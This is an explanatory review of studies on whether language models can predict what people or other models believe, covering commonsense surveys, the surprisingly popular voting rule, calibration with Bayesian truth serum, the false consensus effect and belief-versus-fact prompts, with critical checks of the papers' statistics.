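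Nguyen and colleagues also let GPT-4o continue past its first word, and some of its explanations cast doubt on its answers. Asked whether it agreed with an aphorism urging people to discard the prejudice that truth must be tangible, GPT-4o sometimes replied "no" and then explained that it tended to agree. When it had to explain first, it answered "yes" in all 100 attempts. Some of the apparent gaps between models' own answers and their predictions may therefore come from requiring models to answer in their first word.

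The predictions also have problems. One statement advises people to test their ideas, follow the evidence and remember that they could be wrong. GPT-4o sometimes predicted that most people would not agree, on the grounds that many find this hard to do. But people can agree with advice they find hard to follow. For a statement about charter schools and tax money, one reply noted that opinions vary and that it was unclear whether most people would agree, but ended with "no". A yes-or-no format records this uncertainty as a prediction that most people would disagree.

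### How models rank against people

The median person had a commonsensicality of 79.4%. To compare a model with a person fairly, Nguyen and colleagues scored the model on only the 50 statements that the person had rated. By this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best model, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third of people.

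People had a small advantage because their own answers helped determine the majority. When Nguyen and colleagues added each model's vote to the count, the models' scores rose by one to two points and their ranking hardly changed.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. One variant told the model that it was an independent participant in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. This raised GPT-4o's score from 75.2% to 81.3% and moved it from 18th place to a tie for second. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.5 points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 76.8% to 63.7%. A model's rank among people therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

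A model that ranks low on commonsensicality can still do well on other measures. Across 24 models, commonsensicality had no significant correlation with ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the one they prefer. It didn't correlate with scores on an elementary science quiz either. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, scored 80.4% on commonsensicality, well ahead of GPT-5. Within a family, larger models tended to score higher, by an average of 8.6 points for a tenfold increase in size, though LLaMA-2 was an exception.

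### Models as simulated populations

A model's answers can also stand in for those of a whole population. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 70%, Nguyen and colleagues treat this as 700 out of 1,000 simulated people answering "yes". They then score each statement instead of each respondent. A statement's consensus score is

2 × |share who agree − 0.5|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" scores only 14%, because 57% of people agreed with it. A statement's awareness score is the share of its raters who correctly predict their own population's majority answer. The geometric mean again combines the two. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", people and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare as follows.

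| | People | Simulated by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 86% | 95% |
| Expect most others to agree | 95% | 40% |
| Consensus | 73% | 90% |
| Awareness | 95% | 40% |
| Combined score | 83% | 60% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always agreed with the statement, but usually predicted that most people wouldn't. In a population made up of its copies, most would wrongly predict that the majority didn't agree.

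Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.13. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. No single model explained more than 17% of the variation in the human scores, although all 35 models together explained 36%.

A model that simulated people perfectly would probably score above 0.60 against the full sample. The 0.60 figure is the correlation between two halves of the sample, each with only about a dozen ratings per statement, and chance differences between such small groups lower it. The models' shortfall is therefore larger than it looks.

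A higher correlation still wouldn't show that a model gives the same answers as people, because the consensus score measures how united a population is, regardless of which side it takes. If 90% of people agree with a statement and 90% of a simulated population disagree with it, the statement gets a consensus score of 80% in both.

### Predicting a majority is not predicting a percentage

Most models' probabilities don't match the actual vote shares. People were close to evenly split on many statements, while the models' probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 on both questions. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that turns a model into an assistant, because it rewards particular answers and tends to concentrate the model's output on them.

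However, a probability near 1 can be correct when the question is whether most people agree with a statement. If 57% of people agree, a perfectly informed model would answer "yes" every time. Its 100% probability of "yes" reflects certainty that a majority agrees, not an estimate that everyone does.

The same distinction matters for people. A chart in CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* compares the percentage of people who agree with statements on a topic with the percentage who think that others agree. The two are almost equal for technical topics, but the second is higher for religion. CSSLab interprets this gap as people overestimating how many others share a belief. That may be so, but the gap could also appear without any overestimation. If 57% of people accepted a religious statement and everyone knew it, 100% would say that most others agree.

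To measure calibration or the surprise gap, researchers need to ask for a percentage, such as how many people out of 100 would agree. A panel's yes-or-no predictions about the majority do not directly provide this.

### Majority opinion and truth

The survey compares both a model's own answers and its predictions with what people think. That is the right standard for the predictions, but it can penalise a model's own answers for being correct. For example, 64% of the public accepted the left-brain myth. A model that rejected the myth but predicted that most people would accept it would get a miss for consensus and a match for awareness, as Claude 3 Opus did for the aphorism about success. A model that made the same prediction but believed the myth would get a match for both.

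Looking only at the statements that the online workers classed as facts doesn't solve this, because the majority's answer is still the standard. GPT-5 scored 77.8% on those statements and 74.5% on the opinions, but neither figure measures how often its own answers were true. The survey can therefore show whether models separate their own views from other people's, but not whether the belief gap helps identify the correct answer.

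Testing whether models distinguish their own views from their predictions about people would require claims with a known answer, including some that many people get wrong. The 50 psychological myths that Koopman and Zuccon gave to four models are promising candidates. The models accepted far fewer of them than people did. The human acceptance rates, 51% and 63%, come from earlier research on 150 psychology students. In another survey, 829 people accepted 43% of the same myths, so the gap between models and people depends partly on which people are surveyed.

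However, the answer key marks all 50 myths as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the verdicts are also debatable, such as those on whether psychiatric labels stigmatise people or whether intelligence tests are biased against certain groups.

Koopman and Zuccon also had the models write short passages defending the myths, then supplied the passages as background when asking about the myths again. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, up from 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 51%, up from 8%. Llama 4's acceptance rate hardly changed. When the passages instead explained why the claims were myths, three of the models rejected every myth and GPT-4o accepted only 8%. The models could evidently produce the popular arguments for a myth as well as the arguments against it, so they may have some of the information needed to predict what people believe.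 However, Koopman and Zuccon asked only for the models' own answers.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* also does not ask models to predict people's answers. It compares the answers of 178 people in Spain with those of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 18 myths and 10 facts about autism. The models' error rates ranged from 41.6% for GPT-4 to 48.7% for Gemini, compared with 36.2% for people. The models did better on claims that the scientific literature directly refutes, such as that screens cause autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives.

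The human figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual items. People accepted the 18 myths 22% of the time on average and failed to agree with the facts 28% of the time, for an overall error rate of about 24%. The study also scored people and models differently. People chose a point on a five-point scale, and only the top two points counted as agreement, while the study converted each model's reply to a percentage of agreement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people know more about autism than these models do.

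Predictions about people would have added little here in any case, because a majority vote would have been right on every item. At most 37% of participants accepted each myth, and at least 58% agreed with each fact. The psychological myths are more useful because people accept many of them, but a good test would mix them with true claims that few people believe. If all the claims were false, a model that rejected everything and predicted widespread belief would make a large gap between its own answers and its predictions look like a sign of truth.

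## Experiments in which models predict other models' answers

To test whether models' predictions help identify correct answers, researchers need questions with an answer key, which the survey of common sense lacked, and a panel that both answers the questions and predicts how its members will answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with a panel of language models. They conclude that polling models doesn't reliably find the truth, and that models are much better at predicting what other models will say than at telling what is correct.

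### Five rules for combining answers

The experiment used five open models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters. Three of the question sets have established answers. BoolQ is a collection of naturally occurring yes/no questions, and Com2Sense consists of short everyday scenarios that either make sense or don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 100 questions from each, plus the 35 yes/no questions they found in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. (A fourth set asked for forecasts, and there no rule did much better than a coin toss.)

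Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. One prompt asked only for the answer. Another asked "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" and then asked the same about "no". A third asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

The researchers then combined each model's repeated answers under five rules, so all the votes in a panel come from the same model. The table shows how often each rule gave the correct answer at the higher temperature, averaged over the models. Gemma is missing from the Com2Sense results.

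| Rule | How it chooses | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average accuracy of a single answer | 72.0% | 63.7% | 19.7% |
| Majority vote | Most frequent answer | 73.6% | 46.4% | 18.9% |
| Highest confidence | Answer with the highest stated confidence | 71.8% | 48.1% | 15.6% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Confident votes count for more | 73.8% | 46.1% | 15.6% |
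| Prediction-weighted vote | Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 71.9% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Surprisingly popular | Answer more common than predicted | 74.0% | 49.7% | 19.3% |

No rule for combining answers improved much on a single answer. On BoolQ, majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, but made no real difference to the other three models. GPT-OSS-20B was also the model whose answers varied most. Voting can only correct errors if copies of a model give different answers, and most of these votes seem to have been lopsided. Changing the temperature altered a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases overall, and in 0.4% for Gemma.

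The surprisingly popular rule had the highest average of the five rules on all three sets, but its lead was less than half a point on two of them. Differences this small mean little, because with 100 questions the 95% confidence interval for a majority vote on BoolQ is 15 to 19 points wide. The experiment could easily have missed a rule that helped by two or three points. It does rule out an improvement as large as the one people's predictions brought on state capitals, at least for these models and questions.

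The other rule that uses predictions, which weights votes by predicted popularity, had inconsistent results. It gave Gemma, the smallest model, its best results on both BoolQ (69.9%, against 61.0% for a majority vote) and the exam (37.4% against 28.7%), but it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's BoolQ score by 13 points. A real advantage would probably appear in more than the smallest model.

Conflicting instructions in the prompt may have caused some predictions to be recorded as 50%. The prompt told models to "give just a number 0–100" but also to follow a format with separate figures for "yes" and "no". The program that read the replies looked for a number next to "yes" or "no" and recorded 50% if it didn't find one. A reply of just "80" would therefore have counted as predicting an even split. Such predictions bring the results of the surprisingly popular rule closer to those of a majority vote.

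### When everyone gives the same answer

The rule can also repeat the majority vote when the predictions are good. Suppose all 25 models on a panel answer that the left-brain claim is true and predict, on average, that 90% of models will give that answer. The vote for "true" is 100%, ten points more than predicted, so "true" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, even though the claim is a myth.

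| Actual vote for "true" | Average prediction for "true" | Surprise gap of "true" | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +10 points | True |
| 100% | 60% | +40 points | True |
| 96% | 90% | +6 points | True |
| 96% | 98% | −2 points | False |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | Depends on how the rule breaks ties |

A unanimous panel like this is saturated, meaning that its answer can't have a negative surprise gap, because no one can predict more than 100% agreement. The gap also doesn't measure how well supported the answer is. In the second row, the unanimous answer has a larger gap because the panel is less sure what others will say.

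The last row matters mainly for programming the rule. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues define the rule as choosing the first option if its vote exceeds the prediction and the second option otherwise. If every model says "true" and predicts that every other model will too, the vote equals the prediction, so this version picks "false" even if the claim is correct.

A saturated panel has no informed minority like the people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. A panel with one dissenter in 25 is nearly the same, because the rule selects the dissenter's answer only if the panel predicts, on average, that more than 96% will give the majority's answer.

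This helps explain why the rule and the majority vote scored similarly. The reported percentages imply that, on the 35 exam questions, the two methods got the same number right for three of the five models. The rule got one fewer right than the vote for Qwen3-32B and two more for Qwen3-235B. On BoolQ, the two methods differed by at most about two questions for any model.

Replacing copies of one model with different models helps if some of them can answer correctly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across different models was the best available way to choose among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems, and attributes this to the models making different mistakes. Such problems often have many possible wrong answers, so models that are wrong may give different ones, whereas any two models that get a yes/no question wrong give the same answer.

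### An exam built from models' mistakes

All five models did much worse than chance on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the surprisingly popular rule, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted, and this was right 80% of the time. The models' predictions might therefore seem to contain a strong signal, but one pointing in the opposite direction from the original rule.

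With two options, though, a reversed rule is right whenever the original is wrong, so 80% accuracy in reverse means the original rule was right on 20% of questions, or 7 out of 35. Reversal also gives high accuracy without any predictions of others' answers. Reversing the majority vote would have been right 81% of the time on average, and reversing GPT-OSS-120B's most confident answers would have been right about 97% of the time.

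The scores are this low because Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question proposed for *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. If a model could only guess on 100 yes/no questions, it would get about 50 right, and this filter would remove them. On the remaining 50, the model's accuracy would be 0%, and the opposite of its answer would always be correct.

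Another model that takes the same exam will be wrong whenever it agrees with the first one. If the filter worked as intended and the answer key is right, an accuracy of 20% means the new model gave the same answers as the earlier models about 80% of the time. The low scores are therefore fairly good evidence that models share errors, but they aren't evidence about peer predictions, because the scores would be just as low if nobody had asked for predictions.

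Some of the answers in the key may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The filter makes such questions more likely to get through, because a model that answers correctly doesn't match the key. However, these were not the 35 yes/no questions, and an error rate of 16% would affect only about six of those. If the surprisingly popular rule had been right on all six, its score would rise from 7 to 13 out of 35, which is still below half.

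Reversing the surprisingly popular rule is useful on other questions only if they are already known to have been chosen to make models fail. On BoolQ, reversing it would cut its average accuracy from 74% to 26%.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give conflicting accounts of these results. In an appendix, they write that on Humanity's Last Exam the models show the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule needs, and that the rule "yields large gains" there but reduces accuracy on BoolQ. In the main text, they treat the exam as a case where the rule fails. The results for individual models support the main text on the exam, where the average gain over majority voting was 0.4 points, but support neither account on BoolQ, where the rule was slightly better on average. They also write in the appendix that people who know the right answer predict less support for it than others do, but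 in their own example about Philadelphia, those who know the answer predict 20% support for it and the rest predict 5%.

### A puzzle in the Com2Sense results

On Com2Sense, a single answer from GPT-OSS-20B was right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Majority voting also lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 41.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 51.7% to 28.3% for Qwen3-32B, but raised it slightly for Qwen3-235B, from 75.6% to 77.1%.

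Taking the majority answer can, in principle, lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers three questions 25 times each. It gets the first right every time but narrowly misses a majority on the other two, with 11 correct answers out of 25 on each. Its average accuracy is 63%, but its majority answer is right on only one question in three.

GPT-OSS-20B's figures are possible only if the correct answer very often lost the majority vote narrowly. Even if all 25 of the model's answers were right on every question that the majority got right, about 39% of its answers to the other 61 questions must have been right. With votes this close, chance alone should flip the majority on roughly ten of those 61 questions between one temperature and the other. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report a flip rate of 1.5% on Com2Sense, which is 6 flips out of 400 for all four models together.

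The confidence intervals suggest a more ordinary explanation. For a single answer from GPT-OSS-20B, the interval runs from 61.5% to 63.4%, which requires about 10,000 answers. The intervals on BoolQ fit the planned 5,000 (100 questions, with 25 direct answers to each in each of two parts of the experiment). The intervals for the other two models with a large drop also fit about 10,000 answers, while the interval for Qwen3-235B, which has no drop, fits about 5,000.

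The total number of responses is further evidence of this. The design as described produces 315,000 responses, but the reported total is 375,000. Running three models on Com2Sense a second time would account for exactly the 60,000 difference. If that happened, the averages may include answers that the majority votes do not, and the two columns may not describe the same data.

This is an inference from the published figures, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues may have another explanation. Until someone settles the question, the apparent finding that voting lowered these models' scores by more than 20 points deserves little weight. So does the surprisingly popular rule's lead of 4 to 6 points over a majority vote for the three affected models, which would otherwise be the rule's best result in the experiment.

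### Is the crowd easier to predict than the truth?

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that models' predicted vote shares correlate strongly with actual vote shares, while their stated confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy, but they do not give the correlation values. They infer that predicting what others will say and checking what is true are separate abilities, and that models are much better at predicting.

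Even with the numbers, the comparison would be unfair, because a vote share is an average over many answers while the truth of one answer is a single outcome. Suppose a model's stated confidence is perfect. It ranges evenly from 50% to 100%, and whenever it is 80%, the model is right 80% of the time. The model still gets each individual question either right or wrong, so luck weakens the correlation between its confidence and the outcome:

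√(variance of confidence / variance of outcomes) = √(0.0208 / 0.1875) = 0.33.

Now suppose that the model is equally good at predicting votes. The chance that a panel member says "yes" also ranges evenly from 50% to 100%, and the model predicts it exactly. Averaging 25 votes removes most of the luck, and the correlation between the predicted and actual vote shares is

√(0.0208 / 0.0275) = 0.87.

The model's odds are exactly right in both cases, but it appears far better at predicting the crowd. Replacing the vote share with one randomly chosen vote would make the two tasks comparable, and the correlation would fall to 0.33 again.

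Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also present charts that avoid this problem because they don't rely on the correlation. The charts group answers by stated confidence and show how often each group was right. Accuracy rose more slowly than confidence, so the models were overconfident.

On Humanity's Last Exam, however, some of the overconfidence comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions to which it gives 90% confidence. If an examiner keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will be 90% confident on those questions and never right. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70 percentage points for every model they tested on the full exam, and this selection must account for some of that error. BoolQ and Com2Sense are better tests of the models' confidence.

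The charts of predicted votes have a different weakness. They show one point per model, averaged over a set of questions, and a model can get that average right without being able to predict the vote on any one question. If all panel members agree on every question, saying "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, a model that always predicts 50% gets the average exactly right but is 50 points off on every question. Showing that models can predict the panel's votes requires comparing predictions with votes question by question.

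When models mostly agree with one another, a model can predict the others' answers well just by assuming they match its own. Accurate predictions in this case don't require any knowledge of the other models.

Predictions could look less accurate than they are because the prompt asked about a different group from the one that voted. The models estimated how "language models" in general would answer, but the votes came from five open models made by three companies, and for the results in the table, from copies of a single model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80% of all language models will say "yes", and its own copies all say "yes". The comparison would show a prediction error of 20 points and a surprise gap of 20 points in favour of "yes", even though the prediction was correct. The surprisingly popular rule requires predictions about the same group that votes.

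Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' remarks on confidence are hard to reconcile. They argue that confidence tracks what the crowd will say and not whether the crowd is right, but elsewhere they write that it tracks agreement "nearly as strongly" as it tracks accuracy. If its relationship with accuracy is weak, as they report, then its relationship with agreement is weaker still, and confidence isn't much of a guide to what the crowd will say either.

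The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these models expressed too much confidence in their answers, and that neither their confidence nor their predictions about other models reliably identified the correct answer. It doesn't establish that predicting other models' answers is a separate and much stronger ability, though it may be.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement between models as a warning that triggers a search or a human check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the later conference version of the paper, also recommends treating agreement as a possible sign that a question needs checking. Agreement alone would cause many false alarms. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer was right on 80 of 100 questions, so someone who checked every answer on which its copies agreed would probably check about four correct answers for each wrong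 one. A useful warning would still have to solve the original problem of distinguishing questions on which models agree because they know the answer from those on which they share a mistake.

### Worse choices but better calibration

Peer predictions may still help estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and compared a majority vote with several rules based on the Bayesian truth serum, including the surprisingly popular rule. Each model predicted how the other voters would answer, so the peer group was closer to the panel than in the experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

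Every alternative was about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote. Liu compared them using a McNemar test, which uses only the items that one rule gets right and the other gets wrong. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.031, 0.0039 and, for two of the rules, 0.0078) and remained so after a correction for multiple tests.

The p-values also suggest that using the predictions rarely changed the majority vote's decision, and that each change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An exact McNemar test gives these values if the alternatives differed from the majority vote on 6, 9 and 8 items respectively, and the majority was right every time. Eight items out of 871 is 0.9%, which fits the reported gap.

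A smaller test produced the same pattern on 150 questions from three general benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and ARC Challenge, which has school science questions. TruthfulQA should suit the surprisingly popular rule, since a model that identifies a claim as a popular mistake might also predict that other models will make it. But if a third of the questions came from TruthfulQA, that would be only 50, a small sample for testing this idea, and models may no longer make the mistakes that people do.

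The panel scored at or near the maximum even on the hardest tier of items, which made a further statistical test uninformative. Liu therefore withdrew the claim that the panel beats its best single member until it can be tested on a harder benchmark.

The results for calibration went the other way. Expected calibration error measures how far a method's confidence is from its accuracy. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

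ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group β and *N* is the total. Every rule based on the Bayesian truth serum had an error 21% to 32% lower than the majority vote's.

A rule for combining models' answers can make worse choices and still be better calibrated. Suppose four models vote on 100 items and agree on all of them, but are right on only 85. A rule that uses the vote share as its confidence is 100% confident and 85% accurate, so its calibration error is 15 points. A second rule also uses the models' predictions of each other's answers. Because the models predict some disagreement, this rule lowers the confidence to 95% on every item. It also overturns one correct answer, so its accuracy is 84% and its calibration error is 11 points.

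| | Correct answers out of 100 | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85 | 100% | 15 points |
| Rule using predictions | 84 | 95% | 11 points |
| Majority vote's answers with the second rule's confidence | 85 | 95% | 10 points |

The second rule is less accurate, but its calibration error is 27% lower. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so lowering confidence from 100% to 95% doesn't change it. But when a panel is overconfident, almost anything that lowers its confidence improves its calibration, which depends on the confidence given to each answer.

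The last row shows that the answer and the confidence can come from different rules. In the example, combining the majority's answer with the lower confidence does better than either rule alone. Liu similarly recommends using the Bayesian truth serum to estimate calibration rather than to replace voting.

Liu blames the loss of accuracy mainly on the models' shared training data, which breaks the theory's independence condition. Liu also notes that language models are not strategic agents and that their stated confidence is sampled text, not a coherent probability. The lack of strategy seems the least important of these, because a panel that answers honestly without being paid still meets the theory's honesty condition. Shared errors and poor predictions would spoil the result whether or not the models were strategic.

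The improvement in calibration is also less impressive than it sounds, because a method can have a low calibration error without showing which answers are wrong. If the majority vote in the example had a confidence of 85% on every item, its calibration error would be zero, but a user would not know which 15 items to check. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) warns about this and recommends also reporting discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the example, each of the three methods gives every item the same confidence, so none discriminates better than chance.

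A much simpler method can also make a model less sure of itself. In the medical study, adjusting a single number that scales all of a model's confidence up or down removed most of the calibration error for both models tested, in both languages, without any predictions about peers. Setting that number requires some questions with known answers, whereas a panel can predict its own votes without any. Peer predictions would therefore be most useful where no answer key exists, provided they lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

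## Whether a model predicts others or projects its own answer

Language models give such similar answers that a model can often predict what others will answer without knowing anything about them. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". The less common answers were also similar. When models were asked to name a condiment and didn't answer "ketchup", 91% of their answers were "mustard". These prompts have no correct answer, but models also agree on many factual claims, so a model may predict others accurately just by repeating its own answer.

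### Three sources of a prediction

A model could predict a peer's answer from its own, which psychologists call projection. It could instead use a general expectation of how "an AI" or "people" tend to answer. Or it could use information about the particular peer, such as a certain small model's tendency to accept popular myths as true.

Overall accuracy hardly shows whether a model is predicting others or projecting its own answer. In the invented example below, a model predicts how another model will answer 100 true-or-false claims. The two models' own answers match on 90 of them.

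| Basis of the prediction | Correct on the 90 claims where they agree | Correct on the 10 claims where they differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A typical model's answer | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Perfect knowledge of the peer | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Only claims that the predictor and its peer answer differently can help show whether the predictor is projecting, and researchers can create more of these claims by experiment. They can change the predictor's own answer while keeping the claim and the peer the same, which should change the prediction if it is projected and not otherwise. They can also name a different peer, which should change the prediction only if the model knows something about individual peers. If neither change affects the prediction, it probably comes from a generic picture of how models answer.

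Projection doesn't necessarily ruin the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose each panel member gives a weight of λ to their own vote and the rest to a generic estimate *m* of how many will vote "yes". If the actual share of "yes" votes is *v*, the average prediction is λ · *v* + (1 − λ) · *m*, and the surprise gap is

*v* − [λ · *v* + (1 − λ) · *m*] = (1 − λ) · (*v* − *m*).

Suppose 80% of a panel says Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the generic estimate, *m*, is 95%. Without projection, the surprise gap for "yes" is −15 points. With λ at one half, it is −7.5 points, and the rule still picks "no". Only complete projection removes the gap, but random variation obscures a smaller gap more easily. The result also depends on *m*, so a panel with a poor generic estimate gets poor results even if it projects little.

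### The false consensus effect

In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice tend to think it is more common than people who choose differently think it is. In the classic 1977 experiment, as *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises it, 320 Stanford undergraduates read short stories, chose what they would do, and estimated what percentage of their peers would do the same.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each story involves a choice with no correct answer: whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, sign a form at a supermarket, pay or contest a speeding ticket that contains an error, or vote for a space programme. Each model played 40 differently named students, half Korean and half American, and half men and half women.

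When the models could choose freely, all 40 personas made the same choice in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. Measuring the effect requires two groups that chose differently, so Choi and colleagues assigned the choices. They ran every persona twice per story, telling the model it had chosen one option in the first run and the other in the second, and asked each time what percentage of people would agree.

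The table shows how many points more support the model predicted for an option when it had supposedly chosen that option. The human figures are from 1977.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 (n.s.) | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 (n.s.) | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 (n.s.) | 0.0 (n.s.) | 9.3 | 20.1 |
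| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Choi and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every estimate in one group with every estimate in the other. Twelve of the 16 differences were statistically significant ("n.s." marks the rest), eleven at p < 0.001 and Llama 2's one-point difference at p < 0.05. Significance means less here than it would for people, because the test treats the personas as 40 participants when they are one model answering nearly identical prompts with the randomness set to zero. When estimates barely vary, even a tiny difference can be significant.

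The average difference was 10.6 points for the models and 19.3 for people. This difference equals λ in the formula above, so the models gave their supposed choice a weight of about 0.11, which would leave 89% of the surprise gap. Among the people Prelec and colleagues asked about state capitals, the difference was 24 points, and the surprisingly popular rule still cut errors by almost half.

Only the assigned choice changed in the prompt, so it caused the difference. But that choice was a sentence in the prompt, not the model's own answer. The model may have been influenced by the prompt's emphasis on one option, or it may have been playing a student who, like real students, thinks that others agree.

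The difference needn't be an error either. Under a standard rule of probability, someone who knows nothing about the public should estimate that 67% of people would sign after learning that one person chose to, and 33% after learning that one person refused. That 33-point difference is larger than the one between people's predictions on any story. For someone who has already seen *n* other people choose, the same rule gives a difference of 1 / (*n* + 3), so the models' difference of 10.6 points is what it would give someone who had already seen about six. The consensus is "false" only if the predictions are further from the actual vote than the evidence justifies, and comparing the two groups' predictions can't show this.

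A second experiment suggests that the models were following the prompt in general. Choi and colleagues added reasons against the choice that the model had supposedly made. In the supermarket story, this changed GPT-4's difference from +8.3 to −9.5 points, Claude's from +25.5 to −29.5 and Mixtral's from +40.5 to −33.0. The models then predicted less support for the option they had supposedly chosen than for the one they had supposedly rejected. Even an irrelevant passage raised GPT-4's difference to 19.5 points. The difference also varied with the persona. In the original version of the story, GPT-4's was 15.5 points for Korean students and 1.0 for Americans.

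The free choices are better evidence of the models' own answers. In 15 of the 16 combinations, most personas preferred one option. In 12 of these, the model predicted that most people would share that preference, even though the predictions come from the runs with assigned choices. This fits projection, but it also fits a model that shares the public's preferences. The three exceptions are all about the speeding ticket. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral always contested it when they could choose, yet after being reminded that they had contested it, they predicted that 60%, 70% and 57% of people would pay. These models evidently based their predictions on something other than their own choice.

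All four models are now old. *HumanStudy-Bench* has since rebuilt the 1977 experiment for AI agents, which make their own choice before estimating what others would do. This restores the model's own answer to the experiment, but if newer models also choose almost unanimously, there will again be no second group to compare.

### Checking the fact instead of reporting the belief

A model's prediction of what others would answer can also match its own answer because it judged whether the claim is true instead of predicting their answer. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that some people are left-brained. Do I believe that some people are left-brained?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. A model that checks the claim instead may say no.

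Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models 1,000 such questions, half of them about false claims, in each of 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

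The negative figure makes sense if the models were checking facts. When a user doubts a true claim, a model that checks the claim will find nothing to doubt and wrongly answer "no". When the user doubts a false claim, checking it happens to give the right answer.

Ignorance of the facts is unlikely to be the main cause. James Zou and colleagues asked 24 models to verify facts, and the newer ones were right about 91% of the time on both true and false claims, according to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*. Nguyen and Salim also found explicit fact-checking in 43% of the reasoning texts they sampled. On false claims, models that checked the fact were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for those that didn't.

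To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false claims.

| User's phrasing | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
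| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, the workshop version of the work, tested nine models and reports that accuracy rose from 51% to 88% when the prompt forbade fact-checking. The models could therefore do the task in most cases, but without that instruction they often fact-checked the claim instead.

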